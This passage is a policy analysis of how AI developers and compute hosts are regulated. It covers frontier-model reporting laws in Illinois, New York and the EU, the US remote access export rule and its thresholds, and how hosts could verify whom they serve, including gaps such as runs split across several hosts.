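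Under the same text, developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. As written, that covers a model the developer trained in Malaysia and never released. The only duty that depends on developing, deploying or operating a model at least partly in Illinois is an annual disclosure statement naming the large developer and its main owners.

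The Illinois text also has two gaps that matter more than where the developer trains. It doesn't require developers to name their hosts or say where they trained, so Illinois would learn little about compute hosts even if developers fully complied. The main civil penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, apply only to large developers. A start-up with revenue below $500 million that trains above the threshold would have to publish a transparency report and report incidents, but would not face those penalties if it failed to.

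A developer may also be able to avoid a duty by changing how it trains. New York's final law leaves out distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate larger ones, according to MultiState. A company that can get the performance it needs from distillation doesn't need to move its training to avoid the duty.

### Harder to detect

Training abroad rarely ends the duty to report, but it can make a breach harder to prove. A developer that sells its model in Europe and conceals a training run above 10^25 FLOP is evading the law, and it is less likely to be caught if its host keeps few records. The host itself may have done nothing wrong. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only host other developers' models are not frontier developers under New York's law. The Illinois text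 puts no duty on them either.

Outsiders can sometimes estimate the size of a run without the host's help. A common rule of thumb for standard models is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens (the pieces of text it processes) takes about 10^25 FLOP. A regulator can make this estimate if the developer publishes both numbers honestly, but a developer trying to hide a run would presumably publish neither. The regulator would then need evidence from staff, suppliers or hosts.

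### The American attempt to make hosts report

The United States began to build a reporting system around hosts. In January 2021, Executive Order 13984 directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, placed duties on developers and also called for US cloud providers to report when foreign customers trained large models.

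In January 2024, the Department of Commerce (2024) proposed a rule based on both orders. It covered "infrastructure as a service", the rental of basic computing resources from companies such as Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, providers and their foreign resellers would have had to run customer identification programmes. The proposed rule also included sections on reporting large training runs and on "special measures" for certain foreign jurisdictions.

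The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, wrote in *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy* that a provider would first have to establish which of its customers were foreign, which meant asking Americans for documents too. It would then have to keep each foreign customer's name, address, payment details and IP addresses, with the date and time of each access. If it learned that a transaction could result in a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity, it would have to tell the government who the customer was.

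CDT supported the aim of stopping malicious use but thought this last duty conflicted with the Stored Communications Act, a US privacy law that bars providers from disclosing some customer information without a subpoena or other legal process. It also called the description of the models vague enough to include many of them. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) likewise backed the aim, but argued that deficiencies in the proposal would make it ineffective. (ITIF is a technology policy think tank in Washington.)

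More basically, the proposal could have missed hidden training runs because it covered only American providers and their foreign resellers. A Malaysian company that bought its own Nvidia servers and rented them out would have been neither, so a foreign developer could have avoided the reports by renting from it.

In January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the basis for the reports on AI training. Commerce appears to have neither finalized nor formally withdrawn the 2024 proposal. The proposal's customer identification part has a separate basis in the 2021 order. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026) extends the national emergency behind that order until 1 April 2027. This keeps the emergency powers available but doesn't put the proposed rule into force.

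In December 2026, neither the revoked order nor the unfinished rule requires American hosts to report large training runs. Under the remote access rule, BIS expects foreign data centres to check whether their customers have ties to China or another arms-embargoed country, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Some American companies must also file monthly reports on chips they send abroad. These duties serve export control, so an American or French developer could train a very large model at a foreign host without anyone having to report the run.

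Host countries can write their own reporting rules. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. These disclosures would help the government estimate each site's capacity, but would not reveal who was training what.

### One run, three hosts

Even a country that did require hosts to report large runs could miss them. Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10^26 FLOP. If we round the peak speed of an H100 to 10^15 FLOP per second and assume 40% utilisation, 30,000 of them need about 96 days:

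10^26 ÷ (30,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 8.3 million seconds ≈ 96 days

Suppose the developer rents 10,000 chips from each of three hosts, and each host supplies about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the law requires a host to report only runs above 10^26 FLOP on its own machines, none of the three has to report, even though all of them are honest and keep perfect records.

Running one job at three sites at once is technically awkward because the chips have to keep exchanging updates to the model's parameters. The developer could instead use the hosts in turn, renting 30,000 chips from one host for 32 days, saving the partly trained model, and continuing at the next. The file is small enough to move, since engineers have carried a model's parameters home from Malaysia on hard drives. Finding 30,000 free chips three times in a row would probably be harder.

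Lowering the threshold would make evasion harder, but it would also cover many more ordinary customers. At 10^25 FLOP per host, all three hosts would have to report, and the developer would need at least ten to avoid being reported. But about 800 H100s, just over the remote access rule's threshold, reach 10^25 FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation, whether they are training a model or answering users' questions.

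A capacity threshold deals with this example better. Each host supplies 10,000 H100s, or about 158 million TPP, which is 13 times the threshold in the remote access rule. The rule also adds up computing power across linked data centres, including sites that, according to Katten, "share resources, balance workloads or replicate data as a unified whole". This is a useful precedent for counting several sites together, though the rule applies only to restricted developers and requires a licence rather than a report on the training run. The rule's test for linked sites also may not cover three unrelated hosts that the developer used one after another.

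The alternative is to pool the hosts' records. An authority would need to know how many chips each customer used and for how long, including customers well below 10^26 operations. It would also need to know who ultimately owned each customer, because a developer could rent from the first host in its own name, from the second through a Singapore subsidiary and from the third through a new Malaysian company. Unless someone traced the ownership, the records would show three small customers.

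Resellers make this harder because the operator may know only the reseller. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that operators may now need to know about their customers' customers, and that existing contracts may not give them the right to ask. A reporting system would have the same problem.

The authority would also have to decide which uses belonged to the same training run. Adding up all of a customer's compute would produce many false alarms, because serving users can take as much compute as a large training run. About 8,000 H100s reach 10^26 FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation, and Moonshot was asking European data centres for clusters of at least 8,000 chips mainly to serve users. Dates, chip types, traffic between hosts and methods for telling training from other work could help, but some cases would remain ambiguous.

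Finally, the three hosts may be in three countries. Their governments would have to agree to share commercial records, and privacy law could hinder this. CDT thought even the 2024 proposal, which involved only the US government, might conflict with European data protection rules.

All this makes it attractive to put the duty on the developer, who already knows the total compute used. The AI Act and the Illinois text both count compute for the whole model, so splitting the run over three hosts doesn't change the total under either. Pooled records would still help an authority check whether a developer had told the truth. They could be less complete for that purpose, because the authority could ask particular hosts about a particular developer instead of collecting everything.

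### Will countries with lax rules attract unreported training?

Reporting duties could lead developers to train where they don't have to report, much as companies book profits where taxes are low. This would happen only if the duty depends on where training is hosted, moving costs less than complying, and the developer can do without the regulated market.

The first condition is mostly not met today, because the four laws apply to developers and only New York's depends much on where development happens. It would have been closer to being met under the 2024 proposal, since a foreign customer could have switched from an American host to an independent foreign one.

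Cost is harder to judge, but it can be compared with the penalties in Illinois. The run in the example uses about 69 million chip-hours. If moving abroad raised the rent by 1.5 cents per chip-hour, the move would cost about $1 million, the maximum penalty in Illinois for a first violation. Rent, power and the availability of chips therefore seem likely to matter far more than state penalties in the choice of host. A developer that didn't care about its reputation could stay at home and risk the fine.

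Besides paperwork and fines, a developer restricted by export controls has another reason to avoid reporting. A notification to the European Commission includes an estimate of the computing power used, according to PPC Land, and this could embarrass a developer that was not supposed to have so many chips. But moving to a lax host wouldn't remove its duty in Europe. To avoid reporting, it would have to stay out of the European market or break the law.

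Most leading developers would find it expensive to stay out of the regulated markets. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three state laws have created a de facto national standard, because developers will offer their models in those states as well as elsewhere in the country. This argument is persuasive for companies that sell to the general public, but it does not apply to a company that serves only Chinese customers, or one that trains a model only for its own research outside Europe and America. The AI Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes. These developers don't need the regulated markets, but most of them would escape the reporting duties even if they trained at a host that kept excellent records.

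None of the known cases of offshore training shows a developer moving a training run to avoid a reporting law. INF Tech, Alibaba, ByteDance and the company with the hard drives all went abroad for Nvidia chips. The hard-drive company also wanted less scrutiny from Nvidia and its vendors.

The Commission says that most of the relevant providers have signed its code of practice for general-purpose models. That suggests most of them would rather comply than leave, though signing takes little effort and a developer that wanted to hide would not sign. It is also early to expect much evidence, because the Commission could not fine these providers until August 2026 and the New York and Illinois laws take effect in January 2027.

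The argument would become stronger if governments began to impose reporting duties on hosts within their borders. A host in a country without such a duty could then offer secrecy to developers that wanted it. The remote access rule avoids this problem for export control by applying its requirements to American chips, wherever the data centre is.

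## Which hosts need a US licence because of whom they serve?

Since 19 November 2026, hosts outside the United States have needed a US licence to give restricted developers large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips. The requirement applies above an aggregate TPP of 12 million, or about 758 H100s. BIS added it to the EAR as section 744.24 through the remote access rule. BIS also says that an older provision, section 744.23, has covered some hosts since 2023, a claim that surprised lawyers who advise the industry. It is unclear whether BIS had the legal power to make all of the new rule.

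### From shipping chips to renting them out

The October 2022 controls depended mainly on where a chip was going. Sending an advanced chip to China required a licence, but a Chinese company could still take delivery through a subsidiary in Singapore. BIS closed that route in October 2023 with the "for an entity" wording. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) describes the aim as stopping companies from getting chips through their foreign subsidiaries and branches, but does not mention renting.

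According to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS first advised that renting out computing power was outside the EAR in January 2009, in an advisory opinion on grid and cloud computing. BIS reaffirmed that opinion in 2014.

In May 2025 BIS issued a policy statement that came closer to a restriction. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025), BIS warned that supplying chips to a host that trains models for a Chinese company raises a "red flag" for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A foreign company that trained a model capable of supporting such uses could be added to the Entity List. But a red flag is a reason to investigate, and a supplier who found that the model was for a bank's customer service could presumably still have supplied the chips.

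Under the new rule, the licence requirement no longer depends on the supplier suspecting a military use. BIS reasons that enough computing power can train or run models that support weapons development, cyber-espionage or disinformation, so it restricts the computing power itself. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) notes that the technical definitions of the controlled chips have not changed. BIS now restricts the use of chips that are already abroad, as well as the export of chips.

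### Which chips, places and customers section 744.24 covers

The section applies to advanced AI chips, the servers and other products that contain them, and related software and technology, but not to high-bandwidth memory sold separately. The EAR also cover foreign-made chips that depend on US technology, so Nvidia's chips are generally covered even though most are made in Taiwan. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that BIS kept the worldwide scope of that provision. A host also can't avoid the licence requirement by buying a foreign-made machine that contains a controlled American chip, because the EAR's usual exemption for foreign products with a small share of US content doesn't apply.

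The data centre can be in any foreign country, including a close US ally. Tencent's reported deal for 15,000 B200s in Japan comes to about 540 million TPP, 45 times the threshold. If INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia are B200s, they come to about 83 million TPP, seven times the threshold. Both hosts would need a licence to continue on that scale.

A customer is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or one of the 22 countries in Country Group D:5. Hong Kong counts as part of China. A Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance is restricted, but the Shanghai office of a German carmaker is not. BIS uses this headquarters test in its own account of the licence requirement, although Jones Day describes restricted customers more broadly, including companies merely located in China or owned by people there.

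The broader wording probably comes from the checks that BIS expects hosts to make. Hosts are supposed to find out whether any customer is under "direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in the restricted countries. National Law Review (2026) reports that BIS included this to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spin-offs. If Chinese investors own 40% of a Singapore start-up with no parent company, the host's checks should reveal the holding, but the start-up may still not be a restricted customer. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) suggests that BIS may be extending "ultimate parent" to include control as well as ownership. If so, whether the start-up is restricted could depend on who really runs it.

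### Counting the computing power

A host needs a licence when it "is providing or will provide access to" more than 12 million aggregate TPP. The total appears to combine the access of all the host's restricted customers. WilmerHale describes BIS as counting the access that restricted companies receive at a data centre, so three Chinese start-ups with 300 H100s each would together put a host over the threshold. Chips rented to other customers do not count.

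Sites that operate as a single pool of computing power count together toward the licence threshold, even if they are connected only digitally. A company with 500 H100s for Chinese customers in Johor and 500 more in Batam could therefore need a licence if it runs the sites as one. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider whether to separate the machines that serve restricted customers from the rest. That could help a company stay below the threshold lawfully, provided the separation is real.

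According to National Law Review, BIS can also require a licence when no one has crossed the threshold. If it notifies a supplier or host that particular items present an unacceptable risk of ending up in a restricted data centre, that company then needs a licence. A company that splits its business into many sites of 750 H100s each might therefore receive a notice even if every site is below the threshold.

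### Serving a restricted developer through someone else

The requirement covers computing power provided "to or for" a restricted company, directly or indirectly, so it still applies if a host sells through a reseller in Dubai to a restricted company in Beijing. According to Holland & Knight, BIS's preamble (the explanation before the legal text) extends "for" to computing power provided to an unrestricted customer that trains, or helps train, a model for a Chinese company, or that provides models to such a company.

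The category of providing models could be very broad. Suppose a French developer rents 5,000 H100s in Norway and sells access to its finished model to thousands of businesses, including a retailer in Shenzhen. On a literal reading, the Norwegian host is providing computing power for the retailer. BIS probably doesn't want a licence application for every such case, and a host could argue that the French developer trained the model for itself. But it would help if BIS clarified this in a final rule, because almost any large developer might have a Chinese customer.

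### The exclusion for recommender systems

BIS excludes "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products, services or content to users. A standard example is the algorithm that chooses the next video on a social media app. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exclusion could be valuable to ByteDance and its hosts, because ByteDance needs a great deal of computing power to rank videos.

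The exclusion covers only tools "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for recommendations, and someone has to report the arrangement to BIS. WilmerHale notes that the definition leaves out systems that generate new content. A shopping site could use the exclusion for a system that picks which shoes to show a customer, but not for one that writes their descriptions.

The exclusion is less clear when a host provides computing power for both recommendations and other work. Holland & Knight describes it as applying to computing power that the host provides exclusively for recommendations. On that reading, a host could leave 5,000 recommendation chips out of its total even if it also gave the same customer 500 H100s for other work. WilmerHale describes the exclusion as applying when the data centre provides computing power only for a recommender system. On that reading, the host might have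 to count all 5,500 chips.

The exclusion will also be hard to enforce. Heim and colleagues found that operators usually cannot see a customer's code or data. A host might notice that recommendation chips were running as they would in a training run, but recommender systems need training too. Hosts will probably have to rely heavily on what customers tell them, at least until BIS explains what evidence it expects.

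### What suppliers and hosts have to know

A supplier needs a licence under section 744.24 if, when it ships the chips, it has "knowledge" that they are going to a data centre that crosses the threshold. Awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge, so a supplier that is fairly sure a host will rent 2,000 chips to a Chinese developer needs a licence even if nobody has confirmed it.

BIS expects the seller to ask the host how it checks its own customers, including who owns them. The seller must be able to produce this information to show that it lacked knowledge. If the host can't or won't answer, the seller could still overcome the presumption of knowledge with other evidence, such as contracts showing that a local government has booked the whole site.

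The presumption gives honest hosts a reason to keep good records, because they may struggle to buy more chips without them. It has less effect on a host that lies, because the seller then has a plausible answer on file and BIS would have to show that the seller had reason to doubt it. It also does little about a host that already has all the chips it wants, since that host has no seller to satisfy.

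A supplier that ships chips without a licence must warn the recipient that switching to a restricted use later would require one. According to Jones Day, the supplier must also state in this notice that whoever uses or transfers the chips for that purpose has to apply. The notice makes it harder for a host to claim later that it did not know the rule.

### Chips that are already in the data centre

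A host can need a licence long after the chips were lawfully delivered. Suppose a Thai host bought 3,000 H100s in 2025 for hospitals and universities, and in 2027 wants to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer. BIS says the owner, the operator or another party making the transfer must get a licence first. This applies even if the host bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export.

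Hosts that were already over the threshold before the rule came out have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Counted from 19 November 2026, the 90 days end on 17 February 2027. Applying by then may not be enough, because the host must have the licence itself, and BIS reviews applications case by case with no guarantee of a quick answer. According to ChinaTalk, BIS recently returned ByteDance's and Alibaba's applications for chips without acting on them. A host therefore has reason to prepare for losing a Chinese customer even if it applies at once.

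The timetable is also awkward because the public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, four weeks before the deadline. BIS could change the threshold or the test for linked sites in response, but hosts can't safely wait to see whether it does.

### How much is 12 million TPP?

BIS did not say how many chips the threshold represents. National Law Review calculated the number for common chip types, using a slightly more exact TPP for the H100 than the rounded 15,800 used earlier.

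| Hardware | TPP per unit | Most units under the threshold | Units that exceed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 757 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 573 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 333 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 222 | 223 |
| GB200 rack (72 B200s) | 2,592,000 | 4 | 5 |
| GB300 rack (72 B300s) | 3,888,000 | 3 | 4 |

The threshold is low compared with earlier US policy. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. In guidance issued in May 2025, BIS told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. Pilz and Heim estimate that 750 H100s draw about one megawatt, so the new threshold is roughly a tenth of the 10-megawatt level.

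It is also low compared with what a leading developer needs. At 40% utilisation, 757 H100s take about 380 days to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and more than ten years to reach 10^26. A restricted developer limited to one such host could still fine-tune existing models, train smaller ones and serve users, but it couldn't train a very large model fast enough to be commercially useful.

But the limit applies to each host or group of linked sites, and a developer can use several hosts. With 757 H100s at each of ten unrelated hosts, it would have 7,570 chips and could reach 10^25 FLOP in about 38 days. No host would exceed the limit unless BIS treated the ten sites as linked, which it might if the developer connected them to run one job. Splitting one job across hosts is slow and technically difficult, but the developer could quite easily run separate experiments or copies of a finished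 model at different hosts.

TPP measures capacity, so the length of the rental doesn't matter either. A host needs a licence to rent 2,000 H100s to a Chinese developer for a weekend, although the chips would perform only about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP in 48 hours. It could rent out 757 of them for a year without a licence, which would give the developer nearly 70 times as much computing. The advantage of a capacity limit is that a host can apply it from the contract alone, before the work starts.

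TPP is also an imperfect guide to training speed. The B300's TPP is 50% higher than the B200's because the B300 is faster at arithmetic on 4-bit numbers, which developers use mostly to run finished models. The two chips are about equally fast at the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. A developer can therefore train a model faster with 333 B200s than with 222 B300s, though both clusters are just under the threshold.

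### Three imaginary hosts

A Norwegian host has 3,000 B200s and rents 600 of them to the Singapore subsidiary of a Shanghai developer. The subsidiary is a restricted customer because its parent is headquartered in Shanghai, and 600 B200s total 21.6 million TPP, so the host needs a licence. If the contract began before the rule came out, the host has until 17 February 2027 to get one. It could instead reduce the rental to 333 chips and keep both the customer and its other business.

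A small Malaysian host has 94 servers with eight H100s each, and rents all 752 chips to a Beijing company. They come to 11.9 million TPP, just under the threshold, so the host does not need a licence under section 744.24 for this service. One more server for the same customer would take it over. (Buying that server would raise a separate problem, since chips going to Malaysia now usually need a licence whoever uses them.)

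For example, a British host might rent 2,000 of its 8,000 H100s to a French start-up that has no Chinese owners but is training a model for a company in Shenzhen. The computing power, about 32 million TPP, is "for" a restricted company, but the host's records show only the French firm. Whether the host has broken the rule depends on what it knew. If the Shenzhen company pays the bills, or the start-up described the project when it requested the chips, the host would struggle to claim it didn't know. If the host made reasonable checks and the start-up lied, it has a good defence, but it would need to act once it learned the truth.

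### BIS's reading of section 744.23

The Malaysian host's problem extends beyond its 94 servers. The 2023 "for an entity" wording is in section 744.23, and BIS says in the preamble to the new rule that this licence requirement "has never been limited" to chips that a restricted company receives itself. According to Holland & Knight, BIS also applies it when a restricted company is directly or indirectly the buyer, and when it is the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data centre's computing power, where "primary" means more than 50%.

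The Beijing company uses all of the Malaysian host's computing power. On BIS's reading, the supplier needed a licence to ship the chips if they were for that company, even though the chips are below the 12 million TPP threshold, and there is no minimum quantity that would exempt a small host. The Norwegian host needs a licence under section 744.24 but not under section 744.23, because its Chinese customer uses only 20% of its computing power, which is too small a share for that section to apply.

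A host with mostly Chinese business can't rely on the 90-day period either, because that period applies to the new requirement. BIS says that companies that have violated the older requirement should report their possible violations to the agency in a voluntary self-disclosure. A host may therefore have to decide whether to disclose conduct that BIS considers a violation but its own lawyers do not.

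National Law Review objects that this makes the prohibition retroactive, and the law firm Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past data centre deals "contestable". The usual reply is that an agency may explain what its rule has always meant, which is most convincing when people could have worked out the meaning themselves.

BIS has a reasonable argument based on the wording. Its old advice concerned providing computing power as a service, whereas section 744.23 concerns the shipment of chips. A host could have been free to rent out its machines while its supplier still needed a licence to ship chips that were really for a Chinese company.

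It is much harder to argue that companies should have known about the 50% test. The phrase "for an entity" contains no percentage, and a host in 2024 had no way to tell that 45% Chinese business was acceptable and 55% was not. BIS's reading also fits poorly with the May 2025 policy statement. If every host whose business was mostly Chinese was already off limits, it is odd that BIS treated training for Chinese companies as a red flag for weapons and military intelligence.

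Two other texts provide weaker evidence against the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). An earlier version of section 744.23 controlled items for operating a supercomputer, but only if the supercomputer was in, or bound for, Macau or an arms-embargoed country. BIS had therefore already limited a control on the use of a computer by location. And while the AI Diffusion Rule was still awaiting formal repeal, BIS told "bona fide" data centre operators that they did not have to stop using their chips, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*. This is of limited help to hosts because it applied only to operators whose activities were otherwise consistent with the EAR, and whether the hosts' activities are consistent with the EAR is what is in dispute.

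BIS's reading is most persuasive where a supplier knowingly filled a Chinese customer's order. Many hosts in Southeast Asia probably had a Chinese tenant in mind but no signed contract, so their position is less certain.

### Did BIS need Congress?

BIS regulates exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its authority is easiest to defend when a supplier is about to sell chips to a foreign host, because the supplier is exporting goods and BIS has long made licences depend on how the buyer will use the goods.

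The argument is harder when the chips are already in the host's building. A host that takes on a Chinese customer ships nothing, and according to BIS's advice of 2009 and 2014, the EAR did not cover what it was doing. BIS addresses this by treating the change to a prohibited use as a transfer within the country. The EAR already define such a transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within one foreign country. A Thai factory that buys a machine tool to make car parts and then uses it to make missile parts has made a transfer without moving the machine.

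Critics can reply that the host, unlike the factory, has not changed what it does with its own machines, because it is still renting out computing power. If each new customer meant a new end use, much of ordinary cloud computing abroad could fall under the EAR. BIS avoids that result by counting only changes to a prohibited use. Even so, WilmerHale thinks BIS appears to be claiming power over a service that foreign companies provide, and calls this a significant exception to BIS's widely cited guidance. Legal 500 says the change narrows the old position but leaves part of it in place.

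BIS's authority looks weakest over a host that changes nothing. Suppose the Norwegian host signed its contract in 2025, receives no new chips, and sees no change in its customer's use. It is hard to find either an export or a transfer in that case, and WilmerHale points out that the rule does not identify which prohibition the host's licence would lift. The threat of "future export restrictions" suggests that BIS may be relying on the host's need for more chips. That could be enough to make a growing company apply for a licence, but a host that is content with its existing machines might wait.

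The Remote Access Security Act would have avoided much of this argument. Congress described the bill as expanding the 2018 Act so that the government could restrict foreign adversaries' access to technologies, including AI chips, "remotely through cloud computing services". BIS's support for the bill is decent but not conclusive evidence that BIS thought it needed a change in the law. Agencies sometimes ask Congress to confirm a power they believe they already have, to discourage lawsuits.

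The bill had some bipartisan support but had not become law when BIS issued its rule. If the House and Senate do not pass the same text before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again. If it passes, BIS will have a firmer basis for regulating hosts from then on. It would do little to settle the dispute over section 744.23, which is about what the law meant in 2023.

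Government departments may also have disagreed about whether to issue the rule. In its announcement, BIS said that the National Security Council and the Treasury Department had directed the work and written the rule. Agencies rarely stress that others wrote their rules, and WilmerHale takes the statement as a sign of such a disagreement. The announcement is weak evidence about whether the rule is lawful, though a host that challenged the rule might quote it.

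### Data centres inside the United States

Section 744.24 doesn't apply to data centres in the United States. Its licence requirement applies only to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, and National Law Review points out that chips installed in Texas have undergone none of these. A Chinese developer could therefore rent 10,000 H100s in Texas without anyone needing a licence under this section, while a host in Japan would need one to rent 758 H100s to the same developer. Other US laws could still apply, for example if the developer were under sanctions.

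The difference has some logic, because American authorities can inspect a site in Texas, demand its records and shut off a customer much more easily than they can in Johor. But they must first know where to look, and the 2024 proposal that would have helped them remains unfinished. The exemption also makes it easier for foreign hosts to argue that the rule sends their customers to American competitors.

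WilmerHale notes that section 744.24 has no exception for foreign data centres that US companies operate. An American cloud company with a site in Norway therefore has to count the chips its Chinese customers use there, just as a Norwegian company does, though it could offer those customers machines in Virginia instead.

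## What evidence shows whom a host serves?

Whether a host needs a licence under the remote access rule depends on who its customers are and how much computing power they get. The host's own records are better evidence of the computing power than of who the customers are. Outsiders have other evidence, but most of it shows where chips are or who bought them, rather than who uses them.

### What usage records reveal

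A host needs only the bill to estimate how much computing a customer has done. Heim and colleagues call this "compute accounting". A customer that rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days and runs them at 40% utilization performs about 10^24 FLOP. The customer might have used all of that on one model or divided it among twenty, so the total is a rough upper limit on the size of any one job. The host can get a better estimate by measuring how many operations the chips perform, how much data they move or how much power they draw.

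The host can also often tell what kind of work a customer is doing, a practice Heim and colleagues call "workload classification". In a large training run, thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate for weeks. They exchange data with each other in regular patterns but have little contact with the internet. A service that answers users' questions exchanges data over the internet constantly, and its load rises and falls with demand. Power meters and network equipment pick up these differences, so the host doesn't have to read the customer's code or data.

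Software can classify computing jobs well in research settings. Heim and colleagues cite experiments on a public dataset of more than 3,000 jobs run on AI chips, in which software told ten types of model apart with 95% accuracy. Other researchers got similar results for scientific computing, some using only power draw. But the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, on only a few kinds of hardware, and had no reason to disguise them. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high if each mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

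One proposal is for hosts to ask large customers to declare what they are doing, then compare the declarations with measurements of chip use and network traffic. If a customer says it is running a chatbot, but its chips work steadily for six weeks with almost no outside traffic, the host has good reason to ask questions. The host needs other information to find out who the customer is.

### What know-your-customer checks would collect

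In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that hosts get that information by copying the checks banks make on their customers. A host would collect a company's registration documents, tax number and directors' names. It would also record the names, birth dates, nationalities and home addresses of the company's key staff and "beneficial owners", meaning people who own at least 25% of the company or exercise substantial control over it. The host would check these details against government registers, ask what the computing power was for and, where relevant, look into anyone the customer sublet it to.

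The host would then watch for signs of high risk and report customers who matched a profile set by the government. Egan and Heim suggest signs such as money from an unclear source, board members with ties to a country of concern, and logins or large data transfers from such a country. All of these are useful, but a customer can avoid some of them quite easily. For example, a host watching for large data transfers from China would not have detected the engineers who flew to Malaysia with 80 terabytes of data on hard drives.

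Egan and Heim meant the scheme for customers training models on the scale of GPT-4 or above. In 2023 they expected it to cover only a handful of models, and therefore thought the burden on hosts would be low. The remote access rule starts at about 758 H100s, so hosts now have to check many more customers, and it is less clear that the burden will be low.

### Where the host's records fail

The 25% test for beneficial owners can miss investors who together own most of a company. If five investors from Shenzhen each own 18% of a Singapore start-up, they together own 90%, but none is a beneficial owner on shareholding alone. The host could still identify them if one of them exercised substantial control, but it might need to see private agreements to know that. A local nominee who holds shares for someone else is even harder to detect, because the documents are genuine and the nominee has good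 reason not to reveal the arrangement.

Egan and Heim's scheme would also have the host ask resellers about their customers, but a reseller may not answer honestly if that would mean losing a sale.

Heim and colleagues recommend that hosts record how fast a customer is computing as well as the running total, to catch developers that split a run among several hosts. Someone who rents 30,000 chips for a month may stay below a reporting threshold for the total, but the speed suggests that the month could be one stage of a larger run. Hosts could also compare customer lists. Egan and Heim mention private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names on both their lists without revealing the rest. This would miss a developer that used a different company name at each host, unless the hosts also compared beneficial owners. Egan and Heim also note that US antitrust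 law may restrict such sharing between competitors, and recommend official guidance on what the law allows.

All of this assumes that the host wants to know. Banking history suggests that many businesses would rather not. US banks had a duty to report large cash transactions from the early 1970s, but according to Egan and Heim regulators did not enforce it and few banks complied. In 1985 the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000, and reports rose sharply. (Customers also became more evasive.)

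Heim and colleagues think a host is most tempted to file false reports when it has close financial ties to a developer. This is a concern for the hosts in Southeast Asia that depend on one Chinese tenant. Heim and colleagues suggest spot checks, a register of chip sales and a whistleblower scheme, all of which would give a government information that the host had not selected.

### Warning signs in a chip order

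Chip suppliers are well placed to notice a suspicious host, at least while it is still buying. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists 11 red flags for them. Several concern addresses, such as a large order going to a private home or a freight forwarder, or a buyer that shares premises with a company on a US restricted list. Another is a data centre that can't confirm it has enough power, cooling and space for the machines.

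These are sensible signs of diversion. The first red flag on the list is much weaker, because it applies to any customer that received no advanced AI chips before October 2022, when the US controls began. That includes many honest AI hosts that started up in the boom after ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

Only the last red flag directly concerns whom a host serves. It applies to a host that "does not or cannot affirm" that its users are not headquartered in China. This identifies hosts that rent openly to Chinese companies, but not hosts that lie about their users. BIS therefore recommends that suppliers also visit the data centre or have an independent auditor confirm what the host has told them. The remote access rule's presumption of knowledge has since made it riskier to supply a host that does not say whom it serves.

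### Registers, accounts and loan documents

Company registers are cheap to search and useful for identifying restricted companies that don't hide their ownership. For example, anyone can look up a Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance and find that ByteDance owns it. Registers are less useful when the parent is in a jurisdiction that keeps owners secret. They also list a host's owners but not its customers, so a host with Norwegian shareholders could still rent all its chips to customers in Shanghai.

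Financial documents can be better evidence than registers of who a host's customers are, because lenders and investors want to know who will pay the rent, and lying to them can be fraud. DayOne, for example, disclosed that it gets most of its revenue from one tenant, which a register would not show. But a loan document only describes what the borrower planned when it was written, and many private hosts publish very little.

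### Why Singapore's sales figures mislead

In late 2024 Singapore accounted for about 22% of Nvidia's quarterly revenue, but only about 1% of Nvidia's chips are used there, according to Singapore's government. The revenue figure was based on where Nvidia sent the invoice, and many multinational companies handle their purchasing through Singapore. Some commentators took such a large share for a country of six million people as a sign of large-scale smuggling, but a company can legitimately pay for servers from an office in Singapore and have them delivered to a data centre in another country.

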